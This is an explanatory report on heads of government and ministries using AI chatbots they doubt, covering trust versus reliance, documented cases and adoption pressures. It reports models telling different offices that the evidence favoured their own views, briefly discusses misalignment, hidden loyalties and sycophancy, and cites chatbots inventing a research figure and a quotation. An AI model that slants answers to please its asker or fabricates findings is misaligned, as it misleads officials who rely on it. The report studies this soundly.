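# National leaders and AI models they do not fully trust: use, pressure to rely, and accountability

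## What is the difference between trusting an AI model and relying on it?

In April 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the head of Google DeepMind that he often used Google's chatbot, Gemini, and asked whether it was a bug that the chatbot sometimes did things nobody had told it to do (Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*). Six months later he published an answer from Gemini to support his side of a dispute over who should attend Cabinet meetings (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*).

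Heads of government and their advisers now ask AI models about law, policy and wording, and ministries and armed forces have built the same models into their daily work. Many of these users doubt the answers, the models or the companies behind them, but keep using them. They can rely on a model without trusting it because trust is a belief, while reliance is something a person or an office does. People rely on things they do not trust when the alternative looks slower or worse, or when nobody has arranged one.

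### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best known in the West come from three American companies: OpenAI (whose models run ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). A vendor is a company that supplies a model to a government, directly or through a contractor.

Developers train these models in two broad stages. In the first, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. When a prediction is inaccurate, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the second, developers train the model on answers rated by people or other models and on tasks with checkable results, until it follows instructions and can hold a conversation.

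The first stage makes a model fluent with little extra effort, but it doesn't reliably make the model truthful. Sentences about research findings often include a percentage, and a model that has learned this pattern can supply one even when it has no basis for it. Many products now run a web search before answering, which helps, but the model still writes the summary.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was actually a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups, and it neither looked at memory nor contained that figure. He caught the error because the paper was his, but he points out that nothing in the prose would have alerted anyone else. A New York Times reporter missed a similar error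 when an AI tool turned a summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, into a quotation, which the newspaper printed. Willison (2026) reproduces a note in which the editors conceded that the reporter should have checked.

Single cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutral questions about the claims it was investigating. It found multiple errors, including answers that wrongly placed pictures and footage in Iran or Israel. But these were disputed claims, many of them about breaking news, so the result does not apply directly to a question about, say, pension law.

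A developer also cannot fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. Engineers wrote the training procedure, but they did not write the rules that the trained model follows. Those rules are spread across the model's parameters, and nobody can read them off as reasons. Researchers can trace only parts of the computation behind some outputs. Asking the model to explain itself produces more text from the same process. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) says there is no reason to believe that a source a chatbot reports is the part of its data that generated the answer. (The link is probably closer when the product has just run a search.) She adds that a reader can still open the source and check whether it agrees with the answer, but this takes time.

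### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard account is Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which concerns autopilots and factory controllers. It treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, which is why Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without completely determining it.

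A head of government trusts an AI system if they believe that the system, or the company behind it, will do what they need when they cannot check. The system and its maker are trustworthy if that belief would be correct, whether or not the leader holds it. Reliance means acting on the system's output, or arranging work so that people cannot easily do it without the system.

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. In one of their examples, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The usual name for this failing is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and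 lost much of the benefit.

Trust has to be right for each task as well as overall, because a system can be good at one task and poor at another. A minister with a single opinion of "AI" has what Lee and See call low functional specificity. Such a minister trusts a model's summary of an attached document, which may deserve a good deal of trust, as much as its recall of a court ruling, which may deserve much less. Trust also has to change over time, since a vendor can replace the model without changing the interface. A suspicious temperament does not replace these judgments. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

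Trust (the attitude) and reliance (the behaviour) can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. Three of the examples below come from *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, an interim study of Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group.

| | Relies on the model | Does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts it** | Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts | The British government retired Redbox, its own chatbot for officials, in 2025, soon after holding it up as a success |
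| **Distrusts it** | The US Department of War broke with Anthropic in 2026 while Claude was still at work in its systems | German federal guidelines on AI include the aim of avoiding reliance on US companies |

None of these examples is clear-cut. Wildberger's trust is inferred from his habits, since he told the newspaper Die Zeit that he usually goes four or five rounds with the model, most often Claude. But when AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Redbox had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, and by October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. This did not require anyone to lose trust in Redbox, though many of its users presumably moved to another chatbot. The German guidelines set an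 aim rather than a ban, and Wildberger, the digital minister, favours an American chatbot.

Distrust combined with reliance doesn't fit Lee and See's diagram, in which distrust leads to disuse. They also use "distrust" to mean trusting a system less than it deserves, whereas in ordinary speech an official can be right to distrust a bad system. But their reasoning allows for the combination. If circumstances can stop people from using a machine they trust, then a deadline, an order or the lack of any other tool can keep them using one they doubt. The reporter Lee, in *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*, took the president's question in April as a joke. If it was more than that, President Lee also belongs among those who rely on what they distrust.

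### What exactly a leader may distrust

Someone who says "I don't trust it" may mean the answer, the model or the company, and people seem able to tell these apart. In *Ties of Trust*, Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025) had 29 people in Greece try a tool that analysed election speeches with ChatGPT, and asked them separately about the model, the specialists involved, the tool and the organisations hosting it. Human checking of the output raised trust, and a lack of transparency lowered it. The participants were mostly university students, so the study is better evidence that people make these distinctions than of how ministers make them.

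Doubt about accuracy is the easiest kind to act on. Staff can check the original source, test the model on questions they can already answer, and ask it the same question in different words.

Doubt about the model's aims is harder to resolve. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims that differ from those its developers or users intend. A hidden loyalty is a concealed disposition to favour a particular company, state or person. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, is a more familiar and usually milder fault. Checking facts will not reliably expose any of these, because an answer can be correct in every sentence and still be slanted by what it omits. Staff have to look for patterns over many answers, by changing who appears to be asking or by comparing models from different developers, and they can limit what the model is able to do. Lee and See's scheme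 is less helpful here because one of its bases for trusting a machine is purpose, meaning the designers' intent. That is a reasonable basis for trusting an autopilot, but a language model acquires its dispositions in training, and these may not be the ones its designers intended.

The third doubt concerns the vendor. Even if its model is accurate and well behaved, a company might mishandle the queries it receives, change the model without notice, raise its price, forbid certain uses or withdraw the service. Governments can address these risks through contracts, inspection rights or a second supplier, or by running the model themselves. Switzerland's GovGPT, an assistant for federal officials, uses LLaMA, a model that Meta has released for others to run. Governments can also exclude a company. In the United States, a supply-chain risk designation is a legal finding that a product endangers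 national security systems, and it allows the government to exclude the product from those systems.

Resolving one of these doubts does little to resolve the others. Even the best contract would not have changed Illingworth's 27%. A ministry that moves to a model on its own servers gains control over its data and its supply, but any slant the developer trained into the model remains.

### Four depths of reliance

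What a bad answer can cost, and how hard it is to stop, depends on how far into the work the model has got.

The shallowest use is when leaders put their own questions to an AI model. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) reported that Ulf Kristersson, as Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for a "second opinion", to find out what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite. When Peter Kyle was Britain's technology secretary, New Scientist obtained seven of the questions he had put to ChatGPT, including why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI and what digital inclusion means. According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), President Lee said he used AI to check legal facts, not to decide how to govern. In all these cases, the person asking sees the whole answer and could stop using AI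 this way at any time.

When staff draft a text, the leader may not know that an AI model contributed to it. *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, Press Association, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Mail on Sunday published a picture of an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street said the aide had asked for feedback on an existing draft, according to New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026). Han reports that in Washington, text from Claude ended up by accident in a summary accompanying an amendment to a defence bill, and that Representative Anna Paulina Luna defended her staff's use of AI.

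Ministries also use AI models for routine work. At its peak, officials were sending Redbox 30,000 messages a week, and Britain's Ministry of Justice has a deal with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT to 2,500 civil servants. Few of these exchanges matter much on their own, but no one person can end the practice, and staff develop templates and working habits around it.

At the deepest level, the model is a component of military or administrative software, and people may depend on it without opening a chatbot. Albania designed Diella, its "AI minister", to handle public procurement. To remove the model, engineers have to find a replacement, then adapt and retest the parts of the system around it. Lock-in is dependence that makes a product slow or expensive to leave, and it tends to increase the more deeply a model is built into a system. The quick end of Redbox suggests that lock-in is not inevitable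 in office work, at least where the substitute is free.

### How a model's advice reaches a leader

Most of what a head of government reads comes through staff in the leader's office, so a model's advice often arrives second- or third-hand. An official turns a problem into a prompt, and the model's answer includes some considerations and leaves out others. The official edits the answer, a senior colleague merges it with other papers, and the leader receives a page or two without the prompt or the answers that a different prompt would have produced.

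Those other answers can differ a good deal. Guidance for civil servants often recommends adding context to a prompt, such as which minister the text is for. AlgorithmWatch tested the effect of such context by having a model draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong rules, the other from the office of the centre-right politician Friedrich Merz, which worried about the burden on business. Both emails asked for an evidence-based view. The model wrote that the evidence favoured strong regulation in its reply to the first office and the case against it in its reply to the second, with "medium" confidence both times. In another test, the researchers changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power, from a university institute to a foundation that opposes nuclear power, and the model's rating of the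 argument's strength fell from 0.78 to 0.58. Many people would do the opposite and take an argument more seriously when it comes from a habitual opponent. These were small tests, and some similar changes had no such effect. An official who tries only one wording can't tell whether another would have changed the answer.

Several officials who put similar prompts to similar models may get similar answers, which will look to the leader like agreement among advisers. Caveats can also be lost before the advice reaches the leader. When the US administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, outside observers worked out a formula that reproduced the numbers. They found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits, with warnings that the method was extremely simplistic. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from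 a chatbot. If it did, somebody disregarded the warnings or left them out before the announcement.

Britain's official guidance on AI tells civil servants to review and validate what a model produces. AlgorithmWatch points out that this assumes the reviewer can tell what the model contributed. The official who typed the prompt can do so, but a prime minister reading the finished note usually can't and has to trust the official instead.

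## How do national leaders and their offices use AI models?

Heads of government use chatbots to look up facts and get a second opinion. Ulf Kristersson of Sweden and Lee Jae Myung of South Korea have both said they do. Most evidence of chatbots being used for drafting concerns aides, and the evidence of their use for summarising comes from legislatures. Only one published account connects a question a leader asked a chatbot to a government decision. It concerns President Trump and Venezuela and relies on unnamed officials.

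These leaders and their aides used ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French service Le Chat, which are all open to the public. Albania's Diella is an official system with a seat in the cabinet, but it has so far done much less than its title suggests.

### Facts and second opinions

Kristersson disclosed his use of AI himself, in an interview that the business newspaper Dagens Industri published on 3 August 2025. Thanh Danh reports that he was using ChatGPT and Le Chat, and that he said other members of his cabinet also used AI in their daily work. His spokesperson, Tom Samuelsson, then said that security-sensitive information did not go into the chatbots and that their use was "more as a ballpark", presumably meaning rough orientation.

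Swedish experts disagreed about whether Prime Minister Kristersson's use of AI was wise. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned of the security risks. Virginia Dignum, professor of AI ethics at Umeå University, argued that AI cannot give a truly objective political opinion, and that relying on it for simple things would make Kristersson overconfident in it. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she said. Mathias Sundin, a member of Sweden's AI Commission, thought Kristersson had used AI correctly. He considered a model trained on the whole internet and hundreds of thousands of books a valuable reference.

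Samuelsson's assurance only partly addresses the security concern. The company behind the chatbot can still learn what a government is considering from a prompt that contains no secrets. Dignum and Sundin each have a point about a different kind of question, and Kristersson gave an example of each. He said he asked what others had done, which staff can check against other countries' laws, so Sundin's comparison with a reference work is reasonable. He also asked whether the government should think the complete opposite. That question requires political judgment, so Dignum's objection is stronger there.

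The coverage made Kristersson's use of ChatGPT sound more important than his own quoted words did. PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reported that he wanted a second opinion on "decisions", and Thanh Danh's headline also described him as turning to ChatGPT for decisions.

Chat records are better evidence than an interview because they contain the actual questions. The ones New Scientist obtained from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, are mostly mundane. He asked about small businesses and AI, the definition of "quantum", and which podcasts would give him the widest audience, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. He began the podcast question by telling ChatGPT which office he held. This was sensible for a question about podcasts, but AlgorithmWatch found that details about the asker can also change a model's answers on policy.

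Kyle's question about small businesses had more to do with his job. He asked why adoption had been slow, and ChatGPT replied with a list of ten barriers they face. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025), which reports the exchange, describes it as a request for advice on how to speed up adoption. The two questions overlap, since a minister who accepts a list of barriers also has a list of things to remove. But the records don't show whether Kyle did anything with it.

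The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) concerns a request of 14 January 2025 for an export of Kyle's entire ChatGPT history. The requester argued that no exemption could apply because Kyle had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his role. The department withheld the information on 11 February. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025), the department also refused a request from New Scientist at first, saying that the history mixed personal and official conversations, but later granted it. Someone presumably had to decide which conversations were official. In Germany, Karsten Wildberger's ministry relied on the same distinction when AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts.

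Other public figures describe similar uses. According to Han, Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told The Washington Post in August 2026 that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes. President Lee's office says that he used Gemini to verify legal facts. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, mentions the US circuit judge Kevin Newsom, who in 2024 began asking AI for second "opinions" on the plain meaning of words in statutes.

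### Speeches and summaries

Mette Frederiksen of Denmark may be the first prime minister known to have read out a chatbot's words in a speech. Part-way through an address to parliament in 2023, she said that what she had just read was not by her "or any other human for that matter", RTÉ reported. ChatGPT had written the passage. She conceded that it wasn't always accurate, including on the details of her government's programme. She wanted to demonstrate the technology's abilities and risks, so the speech is poor evidence of how her office normally worked.

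The British case is more informative because nobody staged it. A fellow train passenger took the Mail on Sunday's pictures of an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 13 November 2026, before Burnham addressed Welsh Labour in Cardiff. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* reports that a spokesperson responded on 15 November, saying that Burnham writes most of his own speeches and that the speech he delivered included none of ChatGPT's suggestions. The spokesperson didn't say who had written the draft.

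The denial may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without comparing the draft, ChatGPT's reply and the final text. Even if Burnham's office ignored every suggestion, the pictures indicate that someone on his staff asked a commercial chatbot for feedback on the wording of a prime minister's speech. This came to light because a stranger could see a phone screen. An aide doing the same thing at a desk in Downing Street would leave no such evidence, so the photographs can't show whether this was a one-off or routine.

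There is no confirmed case of a national leader's office using AI to summarise documents, though that is the use one would most expect there. The evidence comes from legislatures. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff, for example, left text from Claude in the summary of an amendment. Schneier and Sanders write that the French government built a model to help parliament consider amendments, and that by the end of 2024 a fifth of US state-level legislative staff reported using AI, while another 40% were considering it. These figures cover all uses of AI, not only summarising. The staff of presidents and prime ministers probably behave in broadly the same way, since they have at least as much to read, but this is a guess.

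### Decisions of state

President Trump has confirmed that he uses AI but has declined to say how. A reporter asked him how he used it as he flew home from Ireland on 13 September 2026 (Raw Story, *Trump's attempt to dodge AI question immediately backfires*, 2026). "I use AI. Yes, I do," he said. Asked again how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Han points out that this exchange does not show whether Trump consults chatbots about policy or law.

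Eighteen days later, Time magazine published an account suggesting that he does. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the main passage. In December 2025, Elon Musk met Trump secretly in the Oval Office, where Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said carried drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present said Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many Venezuelans would likely celebrate. The following month, Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump concluded that Grok was ingenious.

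For what Grok replied, the passage relies on one unnamed person. Tech Times UK's *Bill Pulte Shows Trump Memes Aboard Air Force One* (2026) repeated the story a month later, but appears to add no second witness. (Its main subject is another way for AI output to reach a president. The housing official Bill Pulte reportedly showed Trump memes on the plane, and some were almost certainly AI-generated.)

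Even if the account is entirely accurate, it doesn't show that Grok influenced the decision. Trump was already using force against Venezuela, and Maduro's unpopularity was well known, so a human adviser could easily have given him the same answer. Judging whether Grok made a difference would require knowing what Trump intended before he asked and what everyone else was telling him.

Grok made one correct prediction on a fairly easy question, which is weak evidence for the lesson he reportedly drew. It shows little about how well Grok would answer harder questions, such as who would govern Venezuela afterwards or how neighbouring countries would respond. People naturally read too much into one correct prediction from a human adviser too, but an adviser who was right about the crowds would not usually gain a reputation for being right about every other subject.

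Albania's government has so far given AI only a small role in its decisions, despite advertising a large one. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. The state IT agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his cabinet. He put it in charge of overseeing all public procurement contracts and said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. According to the Tirana Times, the presidential decree that appointed Rama gave him direct responsibility for Diella, so a person still answered for the portfolio.

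Five months later, Diella was still a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert interviewed in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Diella has the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. Bisha says she licensed them only for the portal's assistant, and she is seeking €1 million in damages in court. The government says her claim has no basis.

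By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella had been promised as a way to take corruptible people out of procurement, but prosecutors had accused senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that runs it, of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The tenders in question did not include Diella's own development.

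The government presented a new procurement system on 17 November 2026. The headline of the public broadcaster's report, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026), credits "Minister Diella" with the presentation. In the official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama gives the speech, and most of what he says about Diella is in the future tense. He said the government was ready to start building the system and Diella was being prepared to offer solutions at every stage of a tender. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a virtual file on each business, so bidders would no longer have to collect certificates from different offices.

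That would be useful clerical work, and it could remove some opportunities for bribery. Rama also said that Diella would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, while the agency's summary states that humans will still make the decisions. The two statements are compatible if officials actually weigh the system's recommendations, but the speech does not explain how they would do this. Fourteen months after the appointment, there is no documented case of Diella deciding a tender.

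### How far the evidence goes

The table sorts the cases by use and by the level of the person involved.

| Use | Head of government | Lower down |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | President Lee, by his office's account | Kyle, from his records; Tuberville, from an interview |
| Second opinion | Kristersson, from an interview | Judge Newsom, on the meaning of words in statutes |
| Drafting | Frederiksen, as an announced demonstration | Burnham's aide, from photographs |
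| Summarising briefs | No confirmed case | Luna's staff, from text left in by accident |
| Supporting decisions | Trump on Venezuela, from unnamed officials | Diella in procurement, still planned |

The leaders whose use of AI models has been reported are a tiny share of the world's heads of government, and they are not a random sample. In interviews, politicians describe the uses they are comfortable discussing. Leaks and photographs tend to reveal embarrassing ones. Records requests work only where the law allows them and the ministry agrees that a conversation was official. None of these methods can establish a rate of use, and a leader's absence from such reports does not show whether, or how much, that leader uses AI models.

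The offices' later statements also need some discounting. Samuelsson called Kristersson's use a ballpark, Downing Street said it had not used the suggestions, and Lee's office said he was checking facts rather than making decisions. Each statement may be accurate, but these offices had a reason to make the use sound minor. Rama had the opposite incentive, since an AI minister brought Albania worldwide attention.

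This evidence doesn't show how often a model's advice changes a decision. To measure that, a researcher would need the leader's view before asking the model, the prompt, the answer, the competing advice and the final choice. Kyle's records contain a prompt and an answer. The Venezuela story includes a question, a paraphrased answer and a later decision, but nothing about what happened between the answer and the decision. Only Burnham's office has said what effect the advice had, and it said there was none.

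Frequent use would not prove influence either. A prime minister who asks a chatbot to argue against a plan, and then keeps the plan, may have used the chatbot well without changing the decision. Influence is probably hardest to trace among staff, and of these cases only the photographs from the Cardiff train show a head of government's own staff using a chatbot.

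## What pushes governments to adopt models they doubt?

Six pressures push governments to adopt AI models they doubt: rivalry with other states, orders from superiors, short deadlines, colleagues' expectations, cheap or bundled offers from vendors, and fear of blame for holding back. An official can face all six at once. Several affect the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), which has published its adoption orders in some detail. British ministers also want officials to use AI more, but have mainly encouraged this.

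### Rivalry between states

A government that fears falling behind a rival may adopt an AI system sooner than it would on merit alone. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, argues for doing so in the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells senior staff that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't say whether he means models that pursue the wrong aims or only offices that haven't agreed on a plan, but either way he prefers an early system with problems to a later one with fewer.

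President Trump gives a similar reason in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. He writes that bureaucracy slowed American adoption under earlier administrations, while competitors deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight. He orders security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that in September the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

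Neither order's public text includes an estimate of how much a few months' lead is worth or how much harm an unreliable system might do to the side that deploys it. The argument from rivalry depends on how the two compare.

### When does haste pay?

Suppose two rival governments each choose between adopting AI cautiously, after thorough testing, and adopting it fast. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one government, and the other's follow the same pattern.

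| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **This government is cautious** | 3 | 1 |
| **This government is fast** | 4 (or 2.5, if an unreliable system also harms its user) | 2 |

If going fast against a cautious rival is worth 4, it beats caution, which is worth 3. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth 2 and caution is worth 1. Each government therefore does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both go fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither government thinks highly of the technology.

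If haste against a cautious rival is worth 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the system sometimes misreads intelligence and its user suffers for it, then haste is worth less than caution, which still gets 3. Mutual caution is now stable, because neither government gains by switching to haste. Mutual haste is also stable, because a government facing a fast rival still gets 2 by going fast and only 1 by being careful.

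Each government's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is cautious. The expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* for caution and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* for haste, so caution is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to rush or be cautious would therefore do better to rush, even if it knows the system will hurt it.

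One could object that the harm should apply to more than one cell of the table. If an unreliable system lowers its user's payoff by 1.5 when the rival is cautious, it might do the same when the rival is fast, reducing the 2 to 0.5. Caution would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. But the 2 may already include some of that harm, and subtracting the full 1.5 would then count that part twice.

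A government would need to know how often the system fails at the task, how much harm each failure does, and how long a lead lasts to tell which case it is in. If both sides can buy or download similar models within a few months, the first to adopt gains little. Whether each side can observe the other's pace also matters, because caution is worthwhile only for a government that is fairly confident its rival is being careful.

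Rivalry is also a reason to hurry only if the rival's adoption would do some harm, and often it wouldn't. An air force could lose a battle to a better-equipped opponent, but Denmark's health ministry loses nothing if Sweden's summarises letters faster. Rivalry therefore explains haste much better in armed forces than in most civilian offices.

### Orders from above

Few officials face the choice in that game, because their superiors have already made it for them. Officials can be ordered to use AI whether or not they believe the model is any good.

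Hegseth's strategy contains several such orders. He wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he makes a vendor's ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion in future purchases. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to appoint someone to lead AI integration. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. Hegseth also wants contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, a term that became central to the dispute with Anthropic.

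He has tied money to some of these orders. The department's budget analysts are to review any exercise or experiment that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI for adjustments to its resources. Whether an AI project keeps its funding will depend mainly on measures of how much people use it and how it affects the mission. Usage is far easier to count than effect, so an office that wants to protect its project has an incentive to raise usage whether or not it helps.

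The most visible product of the strategy is GenAI.mil, a secure platform meant to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini in December 2025. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes its growth over the first six months. The department then added ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). By late September, more than two million people had used the platform in a single week, and about half a million were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

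These figures are evidence of use but not of trust. The orders also don't account for all of the growth, since many people will try a new tool out of curiosity.

Trump's memorandum applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. By the time he signed it, the department had agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). EPIC, an American privacy organisation, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

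As safeguards, the memorandum requires agencies to test their systems and keeps commanders accountable for how they use them. But Trump gave agencies the same 120 days to revise their purchasing for "rapid onboarding" of models and to submit standard methods for testing them. An agency that took the full 120 days for both would have been ready to buy models quickly on the same day it submitted its test methods for review.

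British directives are gentler. In March 2025 the government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, pledged to have AI do tasks that officials were doing (Pinsent Masons, *AI ‘mantra’ to drive UK government ‘digitalisation’*). In November 2026 the head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo, updated her objectives, which the prime minister agrees to (Cabinet Office, *Cabinet Secretary's Objectives 2026-27*, 2026). Hill writes in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* (2026) that they now include leading the adoption of AI, and that civil servants are weary of reforms that promised too much. That weariness is one reason an objective set at the top may not change much further down.

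Ministers can step in when official advice discourages the use of AI. In September 2026 new guidance told civil servants to use AI only when necessary, to choose smaller models, and to consider whether a spreadsheet or search engine would do. Within days the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had it rewritten because it did not reflect the government's ambition to expand the use of AI (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*). The original advice was about energy and cost, so Narayan was not overruling a warning about accuracy, and the new version puts more emphasis on checking a model's output for errors and bias. Still, officials can tell from the change that their minister wants them to use AI more.

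### Deadlines and colleagues

A model can write a draft in a minute, but an official may need as long to check it as to write one from scratch. When time is short, officials therefore check less. An official who would always prefer a verified text may well accept an unverified one if the alternative is no draft at all.

Pentagon officials are likely to face deadline pressure to use AI for reports to Congress, because the law often sets due dates for them. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". The quotation does not show that a deadline was the reason, and some of these reports are probably routine enough for a model to draft safely. Still, "do the best you can" is a low standard for a document that legislators use to oversee the armed forces.

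Hegseth's 30-day rule puts similar pressure on the people who test models. They have a month from a model's release to find its faults, install it and adapt the systems around it. If they find a fault near the end of the month, they can either miss the target or deploy the model anyway.

Even without a deadline, saving time is a strong reason to adopt a model. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said a trial of Microsoft's Copilot among 40,000 civil servants had saved each of them 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year. He called the results "spectacular" and said a wider rollout was under way (Kyle 2025, *Peter Kyle's speech at CityWeek 2025*). A minister cannot tell from an average time saving whether the work was as accurate as before.

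Colleagues can make AI hard to avoid even where no formal policy requires it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that an anonymous US official who uses GenAI.mil told staff to run every briefing, paper or other finished product through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. The official said that AI "is not perfect" and that the rule was partly meant to force people to learn a different skill.

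The rule is defensible as a training exercise, and staff can satisfy it by pasting in a finished draft and ignoring the reply. But it means that staff must use the model to be heard, however well they write. It also makes the model's benefit harder to judge. If every paper has been through a model, the official has no others to compare them with.

This is one manager's rule, and nobody has counted how many others have a similar one. But senior leaders have encouraged the attitude behind it. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink says he expects every leader to champion AI and calls carrying out his plan "not optional."

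In Britain, awards add to the social pressure to adopt AI. Romeo (2026) invited nominations for a Cabinet Secretary's AI Innovation Award, whose winners receive vouchers, a signed certificate and a chance to present their work to ministers. The Cabinet Office also advertised for a director, on up to £163,000, to work on "championing, coordinating and tracking" adoption across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). Civil servants who hear about AI mostly through awards and people promoting it may reasonably conclude that voicing doubts would not be good for their careers.

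### Vendor offers and fear of blame

When a department buys a product separately, somebody usually has to write down what it is for and why it is worth the price. Nobody needs to make that case for a product that arrives inside software the department already has, so doubts about it may never come up.

Britain's Redbox lost out to Microsoft's free Copilot Chat partly in this way. OpenAI made a similar offer to US agencies in January 2025 with ChatGPT Gov, a version of its chatbot that they could run in their existing Microsoft cloud systems. This could help an agency meet its security requirements, which is an advantage over a product that needs separate approval, but the convenience is not evidence that the chatbot's answers are good.

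The way officials describe a deal can also make it seem like a smaller commitment. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, representatives of Britain's technology department call their partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intend to scale a tool up instead of using it as sold. That description may be accurate, but it also makes it easier to overlook that the department may be taking on a supplier.

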